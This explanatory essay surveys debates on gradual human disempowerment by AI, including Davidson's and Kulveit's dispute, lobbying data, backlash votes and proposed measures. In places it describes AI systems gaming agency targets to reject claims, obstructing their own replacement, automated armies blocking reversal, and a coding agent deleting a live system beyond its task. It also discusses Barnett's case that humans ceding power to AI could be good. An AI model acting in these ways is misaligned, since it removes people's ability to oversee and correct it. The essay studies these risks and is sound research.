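Culture is the hardest to place. It belongs near the bottom of the table if people's tastes remain their own, as Tom Davidson expects, but near the top if AI-made culture reshapes those tastes, because people may then not want to correct it. Democracies are also hard to place, because every democracy so far has needed workers. The table ranks institutions by exposure, not by how much harm their loss would do. A country would suffer more from losing control of its army than of its advertising.

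### How a loss could spread

These institutions can restrain one another. States regulate markets, for example, and public opinion influences states. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on this.

The influence institutions have on each other can work for or against people. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway governments and public attitudes. States have used their power over the economy to seize citizens' property, and popular prejudices have helped to justify discriminatory laws. Repairs can spread between institutions as well as damage. Governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most advertising for them, and smoking lost much of its glamour. That took decades, though, and governments faced pressure from both voters and hospital bills.

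Another reason is that a remedy can protect people in one institution by making them depend more on another. Payments that replace lost wages make people depend on the state. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI-made culture gains power over what they can read and watch. Giving voters more direct control of the government would reduce that danger, but would also leave the government more exposed to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

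Shifting the burden from one institution to another can still be worthwhile if the second is sturdier. If the ranking above is roughly right, people would be safer depending on an established democracy than on an economy that no longer needed them, though depending on a dictator would be much worse.

The last reason is that similar incentives act across institutions. AI companies profit from resisting regulation, states compete to develop AI, and some people with AI partners want others to accept such relationships. Several institutions could therefore fail at the same time even if none damaged the others. Limits on corporate political spending might stop a loss of human influence in the economy from spreading to the state, but they wouldn't stop a ministry from replacing its own clerks with AI to save money.

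### From profits to weaker rules and back

An insurance company could get into a loop like this:

1. It replaces most of its claims staff with AI and keeps the savings as profit.
2. It spends some of the profit lobbying against a rule that a person must review every rejected claim.
3. The government drops the rule.
4. The company lets its last reviewers go. Profits rise again, which leaves more money to spend against the next rule.

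AI companies are spending money on politics. The American watchdog group POGO found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

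Much more money went into the November 2026 elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, has backing from OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the network's aims included blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who promote them.

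AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, but most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a losing Senate candidate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

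Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary in June. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. So AI money doesn't always go to groups that want weaker rules.

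Political spending may buy influence even when the candidates it supports lose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs spend fairly small sums on races that their favoured candidates were always going to win, partly to reward loyalty to the industry. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Lobbyists try to influence politicians already in office, and it is harder for the public to see whether they succeed.

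The link from weaker rules to more automation has the least evidence. About half of the at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress aim to reduce harms from AI, but rules about testing models or siting data centres don't require an insurer to keep its human reviewers. Weakening such rules would mostly speed up automation indirectly, by making AI cheaper or quicker to build.

### Short-sighted government

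Governments often fund flood relief more readily than flood walls. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this habit could itself cause gradual disempowerment once very capable AI helps run the state.

In Sahoo's account, AI systems show officials whatever attracts the most attention, so money goes to visible crises. Specialists in long-term problems leave or move to emergency work. Officials then hand more decisions to AI because people seem too slow, and the remaining staff lose the skill to challenge it. The AI keeps applying the values its designers gave it, even after the public's values have changed.

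Sahoo models the decline with an equation. Let C be people's capacity to question and change the AI's decisions, and D the share of decisions that people have handed over. U is 1 in a year when that capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. With Sahoo's main settings, next year's capacity is

C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

If officials hand every decision to AI and never use their own judgement, capacity falls by 17% a year, to about 16% of its starting level after ten years. In Sahoo's simulations, after 15 to 20 years capacity is too low to recover. Standard remedies, such as formal procedures for challenging the AI's decisions, only delay this.

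However, the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Sahoo tried other rates of decline and always found a point of no return, after anywhere from 8 to 50 years. This is a weak test, because changing the rates doesn't add a way to recover. Sahoo also reports that redesigned institutions would let capacity recover, but the printed equation doesn't allow that.

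The historical evidence is thin too. Sahoo calculates that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper says this was a drop from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent trillions in both years. Even if the dollar figures are accurate, the fall happened while people, rather than AI, were in charge.

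Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget is not enough to confirm the theory. An overworked ministry could plausibly rely too much on AI and then struggle to rebuild its expertise. The evidence doesn't show that this would be irreversible, or that it is the main route to disempowerment, as Sahoo claims.

### Would people fight back?

All of these loops worsen people's loss of influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Atoosa Kasirzadeh, leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or independence may organise, strike or riot. In 1811 and 1812, the English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI.

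Jedlička expects that AI could divide societies into two hostile camps: people whose living depends on AI and people it has pushed aside. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval before the technology exists, and so change whether or how anyone builds it. He calls this a "social singularity".

Jedlička's objection is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and states to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. But they say little about how resistance might succeed, so Jedlička is right that a smooth loss of human power is only one possibility.

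Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and 60% of each loss returns as a further loss, through lobbying for example. The losses are 10, 6, 3.6 and so on. If r is the share that returns, the total is

10 / (1 − r)

With r at 60%, people lose 25 points in total. If a backlash cuts r to 20%, they lose 12.5. If r is 100% or more, the sum has no limit, so the loss continues until people have no influence left. A backlash could therefore prevent a complete loss by bringing r below 100%, though in this example it doesn't win back the first 10 points.

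A large backlash has already begun in the United States. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states and reports that several Ohio towns passed their restrictions with more than 70% of the vote. In Georgia, where data centres' effect on electricity bills had become a campaign issue, Democrats won control of the state's utility regulator for the first time since 1996. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in construction.

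These votes are good evidence for Jedlička's argument, because voters noticed a problem, organised across party lines and beat an industry with far more money. But the votes were about data centres, not about whether AI should replace people. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility costs and pollution. It is harder to notice an accounting firm that stops taking trainees, or to vote against it, than to do the same with a data centre.

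A town that keeps out a data centre can't keep AI out of its insurance office, because the office can use computers in another state. But if enough places refused data centres, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and automation would slow down everywhere. Jedlička thinks current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. He also accepts that some futures may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. After the Luddite revolt, for example, the mills kept their machines and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

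People can also organise on behalf of AI, as users did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Resistance often depends on the influence that automation would take away. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed scripts from them. To work, a backlash probably has to come while employers and governments still need the people taking part. In the example above, if a backlash cut the return to 20% only after the first three losses, people would still lose 20.5 points, not much less than the 25 they would lose without it.

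## If AI systems do what they are told, who loses power?

An insurance company whose AI follows the directors' instructions perfectly can still dismiss all its clerks. The clerks then lose influence, while the directors seem to gain it. Kulveit and colleagues think the directors could eventually lose influence too, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

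Tom Davidson disagrees. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Some people start out in control of advanced AI. They lead a few dominant states, such as the United States and China, and a small number of AI companies.
2. If engineers have solved alignment, these people can get truthful advice from superintelligent assistants, which would warn them if their decisions were about to cost them their power.
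3. They would want to keep that power.
4. There are few enough of them to agree on how to keep it, and AI could help them negotiate.
5. So these people would stay in control, even if everyone else lost influence.

Davidson thinks everyone could lose power even if alignment is solved, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. David Krueger, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, replied that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones. Davidson qualified his summary in response.

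Part of this dispute is about what to call the outcome. Davidson finds it much more plausible that most people would lose power while a few owners and officials kept theirs. He accepts that this could happen without a plot, if the elite let competition take its course, but he still counts it as power concentration. It would make little difference to a dismissed claims clerk whether a few people were still in charge.

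### Could AI stay partly aligned?

Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI systems don't seek power but persistently fall somewhat short of what people want. Davidson doubts that this would last, because developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. On this view, they would have years to make progress while people slowly lost influence.

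If those systems were aligned enough to try, each generation could help make the next one better aligned. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Systems that care only about scoring well on their tasks wouldn't help much with alignment, but they wouldn't hide the problem either, so Davidson thinks people would probably notice it.

He then lists reasons he might be wrong. Alignment could get harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complicated. It may also be very hard to work out what a person would want after careful thought, however many researchers work on it.

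Krueger's main objection is that people might have a solution and not use it. Suppose a bank can choose between a trading system that reliably respects its clients' interests and one that respects them less but earns more. If its rivals choose the second, the bank may feel it has to do the same. More alignment research would help only if it made the safer system competitive.

Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for faults that somebody wants to fix than for faults that make money, such as a chatbot's tendency to tell customers what they like to hear.

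### A scenario in which everyone loses

Davidson tried to write the most convincing story he could against his own view. In the story, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI products for particular markets. AI systems don't seek power, but the most competitive ones spend most of what they produce on worthless projects of their own, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind.

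People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Some decide that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips is entitled to make them. Others stop caring what happens 20 years from now. Most prefer AI that plays down the problem, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own goals.

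In a second version, engineers have solved alignment, but companies don't sell truthful AI because it makes them look bad. They won't admit this even to themselves, so their own directors don't get honest advice either. A few people still seek the truth, but they control less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote on how to use the rest.

Davidson found both stories more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks the second is unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that honesty might extend to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want truthful systems for their own use. He thinks changes as large as those in the first story are unlikely too, partly because cultures often change when older generations die, and people in this future may live much longer.

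### What happened to the British monarchy

Jan Kulveit questioned why people who hold formal power should expect to keep real power. British ministers and judges still act in the king's name, but the king decides very little. David Duvenaud raised the same example in an interview with Wiblin, asking how kings who once owned everything and had absolute power became figureheads. He fears that people could become similar figureheads for a machine economy they don't understand.

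One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II was deposed in 1688. In the next century, the American colonies won their independence in a war and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. On this account, later British monarchs gave up power peacefully because they knew they could otherwise lose it by force. The AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by the peaceful surrender of others.

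The later part of the story fits Kulveit's argument better. Queen Anne refused to approve a bill in 1708, and no British monarch has done so since. Parliament never abolished the royal veto, but using it gradually became unthinkable. No monarch has dismissed a government since 1834. Ministers ran the country and Parliament controlled the money, so a monarch who overruled them would have had trouble governing.

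Another commenter doubted that medieval kings ever had as much power as they claimed. They depended on wealthy lords, who put up with a king because his court could settle their disputes, and who might remove him if he became too unpopular.

The British monarchy is good evidence that an office can keep its titles and ceremonies long after losing its power, but weaker evidence that this can happen when nobody else wants the power. Monarchs lost power to people who had ambitions and could raise an army. AI systems without ambition would be more like very capable ministers with no wish to rule. A president might still come to depend on them for every fact and action, but could probably dismiss them more safely than George III could have permanently dismissed Parliament.

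### Whose instructions would a government's AI follow?

Kulveit and his co-authors assume that an institution's AI will serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. In Kulveit's view, the head of a large company or state often serves it more than they control it. For example, a chief executive who ignores profits may not keep the job for long.

Suppose an AI system decides every claim for housing benefit in a country. The president orders it to stop paying people in a city that voted against him, even though the law entitles them to the money. The benefits agency is under pressure to clear its backlog and stay within budget.

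If the AI obeys the president, the payments stop. The president has gained a power he lacked when thousands of clerks could refuse the order or leak it. Kulveit thinks that aligning a government's AI with one person would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight it. This is the concentration of power that Davidson would predict.

If the AI follows the law, the payments continue, and citizens can still change the policy by electing legislators who change the law. But laws leave gaps, and an AI that fills thousands of them a day is making policy. Legislators may also rely on AI to draft new laws and interpret existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could then remain sovereign in name, and even vote, but have little effect on important decisions. A good test of whether legislators still have real power would be whether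 the AI carries out a new law that makes the agency's work slower and more expensive.

If the AI serves the agency, it may learn that complicated claims take too long and find lawful reasons to reject them. The backlog shrinks, the budget balances, and the minister sees excellent figures. Of the three cases, this is the closest to gradual disempowerment, because the rejections result from the institution's habits and not from a decision by the president, the legislature, or anyone else.

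Davidson asked Kulveit why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

The minister in this example could change the target if somebody told her what was wrong. The formal goal of a benefits agency is to help people who qualify, so an AI that pursued this goal would warn her. The danger is greater if the AI learned its goals from measures of past performance, or if several departments must agree before anyone can change the target. Dividing authority this way protects the country from a dictator, but it also makes a badly chosen target harder to correct.

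### Leaders who see the problem and carry on

A warning helps only if leaders act on it. Krueger imagines a leader who accepts great wealth and power for the next hundred years in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterward and do as it pleases. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to accept too, since those who refuse may lose their power much sooner. Krueger thinks the race between AI companies already works like this.

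Davidson replied that such a leader could hand over power to an AI that represented the leader's interests, so the story still seems to need misaligned AI. Krueger disagreed, arguing that the leader may have no option that protects both present and future power. He also fears that people will knowingly build AI systems that seek power, even if they know how to build systems that don't.

Davidson suggests that, in the worst case, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won. That would work only for leaders whose systems did reasonably well and still obeyed them at the end.

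Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that aligned AI advisers are the biggest reason for hope. But he pointed out that countries have drifted into world wars that people could see coming, and companies become more bureaucratic even though everyone knows it happens. He also expects governments to keep fully obedient AI for themselves and give citizens limited versions, because no government wants them to have AI that can organise against it. That would weaken most people but strengthen the government, so it doesn't count against Davidson's view.

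Davidson thinks the leaders face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each side gains by cheating once, but both do better if neither cheats. Suppose two companies each gain 3 a year while both keep people in charge of their AI. A company that drops this restraint first gains 5 that year. After that, both drop it and gain 1 a year. If δ is the weight each company gives to next year compared with this year, neither has a reason to cheat when

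3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

This is true if δ is at least 0.5. With these made-up numbers, cooperation might seem easy, since most companies care about next year more than half as much as this one. But δ also depends on the chance that the game will continue. If one company could soon gain a permanent lead, leaving only a 40% chance of another round, even perfectly patient directors would have a reason to cheat.

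Two other problems could prevent a deal. One country's AI might be unable to check another's promises without inspecting its code and training data, which the other country would not allow. Krueger adds that the parties would have to agree on how to share the gains from cooperation, and there may be no obviously fair way to do it.

Leaders may also ignore good advice. Someone replying to Davidson asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today. Davidson thought this did more to explain how people might miss out on a much better future than to explain how everyone might die.

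### What each side means by "aligned"

The two sides often mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so an AI system can be aligned with a ministry that is badly aligned with the public. The table compares four meanings from the debate.

| If "aligned" means that AI... | Kulveit and his co-authors | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| **doesn't seek power** | Everyone could still lose power | This is possible, but probably unlikely |
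| **does what its developer wants, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well** | Everyone could still lose power | He worries much more about power-seeking AI |
| **advises people truthfully and acts in their interests** | It would help a lot, but people might still fail to cooperate | The people it serves would very probably keep their power |
| **does what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection** | The danger would largely disappear | The danger would largely disappear |

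The sides nearly agree about the last meaning. They also agree that the first wouldn't rule out the danger, though they differ on how likely it is. They disagree mainly about the two in between. That disagreement is partly about a factual question, which is whether people at the top could use obedient AI to keep control of institutions that no longer needed them, and whether they would do so in time.

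Even if convincing scenarios do need misaligned AI, that isn't very reassuring. Krueger thinks today's systems are already misaligned. Another commenter pointed out that people could probably survive fairly serious misalignment if the economy still needed them. Cruel governments have usually stopped short of starving most of their citizens, partly because they needed the citizens' work. Gradual disempowerment would remove that protection by making people's work unnecessary, so it could turn survivable misalignment into a catastrophe.

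### Would handing over decisions be so bad?

Davidson thinks keeping decisions away from aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues AI could be better in all these respects. He compares insisting on human judgement to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Handing decisions to AI might even increase people's control over events if it carried out their wishes more effectively than they could.

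This is convincing for many decisions. A patient who lets a surgeon choose where to cut has not lost control of the operation, because she can refuse it or find another surgeon. Similarly, a town council could let an AI system write the bus timetable, see whether people got to work on time, and take the job back if they didn't. This no longer holds if nobody on the council can judge the result any more, or if the bus company will take instructions only from the AI.

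People may also value governing themselves even when someone else could do it better. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even a good, very capable despot would leave people passive, because they would have little reason to think about public affairs. A council that approves an excellent budget every year without reading it might have the same effect on a town.

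Self-government doesn't require people to make every decision. Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates, and most voters don't mind. Elected representatives can still change the bank's instructions. Handing decisions to AI would also preserve self-government if people could still set the AI's aims and end the arrangement.

### Could a peaceful loss of power be good?

Matthew Barnett goes further than Davidson. He thinks human disempowerment could be good even if AI systems have aims of their own.

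In a January 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett compared people to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but many didn't become worse off, and most other people eventually gained. People could similarly benefit from trading with AI systems even as their share of power shrank. In an earlier comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he had complained that "disempowerment" is too vague because it can cover a world in which people receive less than 1% of income but live very well.

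Barnett also thinks that AI systems may matter morally. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he wrote in 2024 that several theories that treat consciousness as a physical process imply that AI systems are likely to be conscious. He expects them to share many human moral concepts because they learn from human writing, and he considers it largely arbitrary to prefer human values to theirs. Barnett thinks people should be willing to give AI systems some control, just as parents accept that their children will have different values and will one day run the world.

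Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what people could offer in trade once machines did nearly everything better, and how the law would help them if they had lost influence over the law too. Barnett answered that they could live off land, businesses and investments, as retired people do. He added that the law already protects individuals, even though each is weak compared with the rest of society.

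Turner still doubted that laws would restrain superintelligent AI, and asked whether chimpanzees could have used a legal system to keep people out of their forests. The law protects one person from others partly because the others want the same protection. AI systems might well want laws to protect themselves from one another, but they could leave people out of those laws, just as human laws against murder don't cover chickens.

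The moral argument depends heavily on whether the AI systems would be conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society with astonishing wealth and technology but no conscious beings to enjoy them. If a peaceful handover led to such a society, Barnett's comparison with children would fail.

Barnett could be right about AI consciousness, but an irreversible handover would be a large bet on it. One commenter argued that more time to learn about AI would be worth the delay, because raising the chance of an excellent future by, say, two percentage points matters far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution. Another commenter thought caution might have been right then too, given what people knew, if they could have used the delay to learn more.

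Some people could also use Barnett's argument against humans. Duvenaud imagines a family living happily on an acre of land after AI has taken over the economy. Others might come to see this as criminally wasteful, because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings who seemed more deserving. If the family had no power, it could keep its land only if others rejected that argument.

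### Choosing a handover

Duvenaud would let people settle these moral disputes later. If humanity kept control and became convinced that an AI civilisation would be wonderful, it could choose to create one. He thinks it would be very strange if the best future required people to lose power or die by accident. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that an unintended future could still be good if value doesn't depend on what people believe, or if the preferences of AI systems also count. Duvenaud agreed that this was possible but thought it unlikely.

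If a society chose to hand power to AI systems, it could set conditions, try the change in one area first and stop if it went badly. But when thousands of companies and ministries each replace a few more people with AI, nobody makes the overall decision. Every step may be voluntary even though most people would have rejected the result.

It also matters who makes the choices. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch uses "successionism" to mean accepting that machines will replace humanity and that people will die out as a result. He writes that some successionists think humanity deserves to disappear, while others see AI systems as humanity's children or care more about short-term goals than survival. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt comfortable with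 human extinction if it served other goals.

These conversations weren't a survey, and AI developers aren't typical of the public. But Critch's argument doesn't require most people to be successionists. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving humans, and to gain power by going along with it until AI replaces them too. This could happen even if their AI systems obeyed them perfectly. Davidson would presumably ask why the other 90% or more, including most of the people in power, would let this continue.

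### How likely do they think it is?

In the same October 2024 post, Critch put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He divided this into two parts:

- **Early loss of control (35%).** People lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities, and this leads to extinction.
- **Gradual loss of control (a further 50%).** People keep control at first, but then slowly cede the Earth to AI, and die out through pollution, exhausted resources or war.

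Critch gives humanity a 65% chance of avoiding the first disaster. If it does, his estimates imply a 77% chance of extinction by the gradual route (the second figure, 50%, divided by 65%). He expected most of the handover to happen between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. These are personal judgements, not the result of a model.

Duvenaud's August 2025 estimate of a 70–80% chance of doom by 2100 isn't comparable, because it covers disasters of every kind and doesn't assume that AI systems do what they are told. He thinks the most likely future involves some gradual disempowerment, then an alignment failure or a faster takeover.

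Duvenaud's estimate also depends on his values. He expects competition to replace people with beings that care mainly about growth, and he counts that as doom. Wiblin asked how the estimate would change if Duvenaud thought a future full of competing intelligent beings was good in itself. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5–10%, with most of the remaining risk coming from the possibility that one permanent power would impose the wrong values on everyone.

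## Would people notice in time to reverse it?

A slow loss of influence should be easier to correct than a sudden one. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson uses this as an argument for waiting. By the time the danger of an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and the AI systems or plotters will resist anyone who tries. A gradual loss leaves time to study the problem as it appears, when people will understand it much better. Powerful AI can also help them respond, unless it is misaligned enough to sabotage the work. If the loss threatened everyone, they would all have a very strong reason to stop it.

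Davidson has a point about timing, since anyone who had tried to write rules for social media in 1995 would probably have written the wrong ones. Jedlička points out that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and an interruption would leave more time to learn. But extra time helps only if people notice the problem and can still do something about it.

### How correction could fail

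Prosperity might keep people from noticing that they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that fast growth could mask a shift in who directs the economy. People usually look for a cause when something goes wrong. If prices were falling and the town council answered letters within a minute, few residents would ask whether the council still needed them.

People also tend to stop checking work that is usually right. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, digital investigation and AI safety. It concludes that as AI agents prove useful, staff review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Sudden failures are much easier to notice than a manager who has stopped reading reports. In one case the paper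 describes, from December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Skills could disappear too. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), skills barely recover once they fall close to zero. Real skills can last longer, though. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick found that people who had studied Spanish at school still remembered much of it decades later. The greater danger may be that firms go without trainees for so long that nobody is left to teach new ones, and that rivals which kept human staff have closed by then.

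Even people who notice the loss may have no leverage left. Clerks who have been dismissed, for example, can no longer strike. People who still have power might be comfortable and see little reason to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armies, where human control might shrink so subtly that nobody notices until it is gone. It suggests long-running studies that could detect the trend earlier.

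Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for remedies than for measurement, because people can design a better tax in 2040 but can't go back and record how often officials overruled their software in 2026.

### What would make a loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI is not enough to meet that standard. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. On that view, a society that can still change course has not permanently lost control, however badly things are going.

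If a country's tax office no longer had anyone who understood how it worked, rebuilding the staff might take ten years and a lot of money. But the AI could go on collecting taxes while new officials trained. Sahoo expects a point of no return partly because rebuilding would compete for money with AI systems that do the work better. That would make reversal expensive and unpopular, but not impossible. Governments already pay for things they hope not to need, such as army reserves.

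An automated army could make people's loss of influence permanent by blocking every attempt to reverse it. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died or the soldiers changed sides, but such an army doesn't grow old and might never change sides. The loss could also be permanent if AI systems ran the food and power supplies and obstructed their own replacement, since people might not survive long enough to build an alternative. People might also stop valuing influence because of AI-made culture, but that seems less permanent because their values could change again.

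People living through a permanent loss of influence might not recognise it, because it would look like a long run of failed attempts to fix things. Nobody yet knows where the tipping points are, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding them among their open research questions.

### What could people measure?

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence over economies, cultures and states. Each would leave something out.

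| Proposed measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| **Economies** | |
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | Work that AI does very cheaply, and who controls the proceeds |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Directors who approve whatever the AI recommends |
| Amount AI systems spend without supervision | Supervision that exists only on paper |
| Wealth of AI-heavy industries compared with industries that rely on people | Whether the owners of AI-heavy firms can still direct them |
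| **Cultures** | |
| Share of popular content made mainly by people | Who chose the content, and whose ideas it expresses |
| How many people have close relationships with AI, and how close these are | Whether the relationships change what people believe or want |
| Tests of how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies | What AI does outside the tests |
| **States** | |
| Complexity of legislation | Short, clear laws that leave the details to an AI system |
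| Use of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | Whose orders the AI follows |
| How far elections and other democratic methods change outcomes | Whether AI or something else, such as money, caused a decline |

AI's share of GDP could be especially misleading. Suppose an insurance office replaces clerks who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $200,000 a year. If competition passes the savings on to customers, the AI adds only a fiftieth as much to GDP as the clerks did, even though it does all their work. A small AI share would therefore be reassuring only if the labour share had held up too.

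Complicated legislation can be a bad sign if people no longer know their rights. But an AI system that explained the law well could leave them better informed than before, however complicated the law became. Researchers could test people's knowledge more directly by describing a case to ordinary people and asking what the law entitles them to, with and without AI help. This would not show whether people could get the law changed.

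Measuring democratic influence is hard even without AI. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American public opinion with government policy on 1,779 questions. When they accounted for the views of rich people and interest groups, they found that average citizens' views had almost no effect. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page were right, this measure of average citizens' influence was already near zero and could not fall much further.

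Counting the people who take part in a process is not enough to show that they control it, either. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) notes that large bureaucracies and financial networks depend on people but still produce outcomes that no individual really governs. A bank could employ thousands of people to support its trading system without letting any of them change the system's strategy.

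Some useful evidence is already public. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for drift in institutions' purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings, which they consider easy to obtain but only moderately informative. A council's contracts and budgets might show that it had bought an AI planning system and cut spending on training, but not whether planners still disagreed with the system.

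Institutions could test whether reviewers still catch an AI's mistakes by planting some. Suppose an insurer's reviewers overturned 6% of its AI's decisions last year and 1% this year. Either the AI has improved or the reviewers have stopped reading. The insurer could check by adding some decisions it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to luggage X-rays. This would show whether reviewers can spot errors, but not whether anyone acts on what they report.

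### Using AI without losing influence

The amount people use AI doesn't by itself show whether they are losing influence, because heavy users can keep theirs and a single use can reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues treat how to distinguish these two kinds of use as an open problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) includes a clear case of each.

Sharma and colleagues don't count relying on satellite navigation as disempowerment. Someone who uses it may never learn to steer by the stars, but she still goes where she wants.

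Now suppose she wants to protect a forest from developers. She is short of time, so she asks an AI system to write her comment to the planning authority. She has lost no skill and could have written a better comment herself, but her only contribution to the decision misrepresents her view. A survey that recorded only whether people used AI would count both cases the same way.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

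In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published their analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote the original gradual disempowerment paper.

People are situationally disempowered, under one definition, to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The definition is "situational" because it takes people's circumstances as given, so a prisoner with accurate beliefs who acts on her own values counts as empowered even though she can't leave.

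Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values. They compare this potential with a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

The rating process had several steps:

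1. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. For beliefs, failing to correct a minor error was mild, and confirming a delusion was severe.
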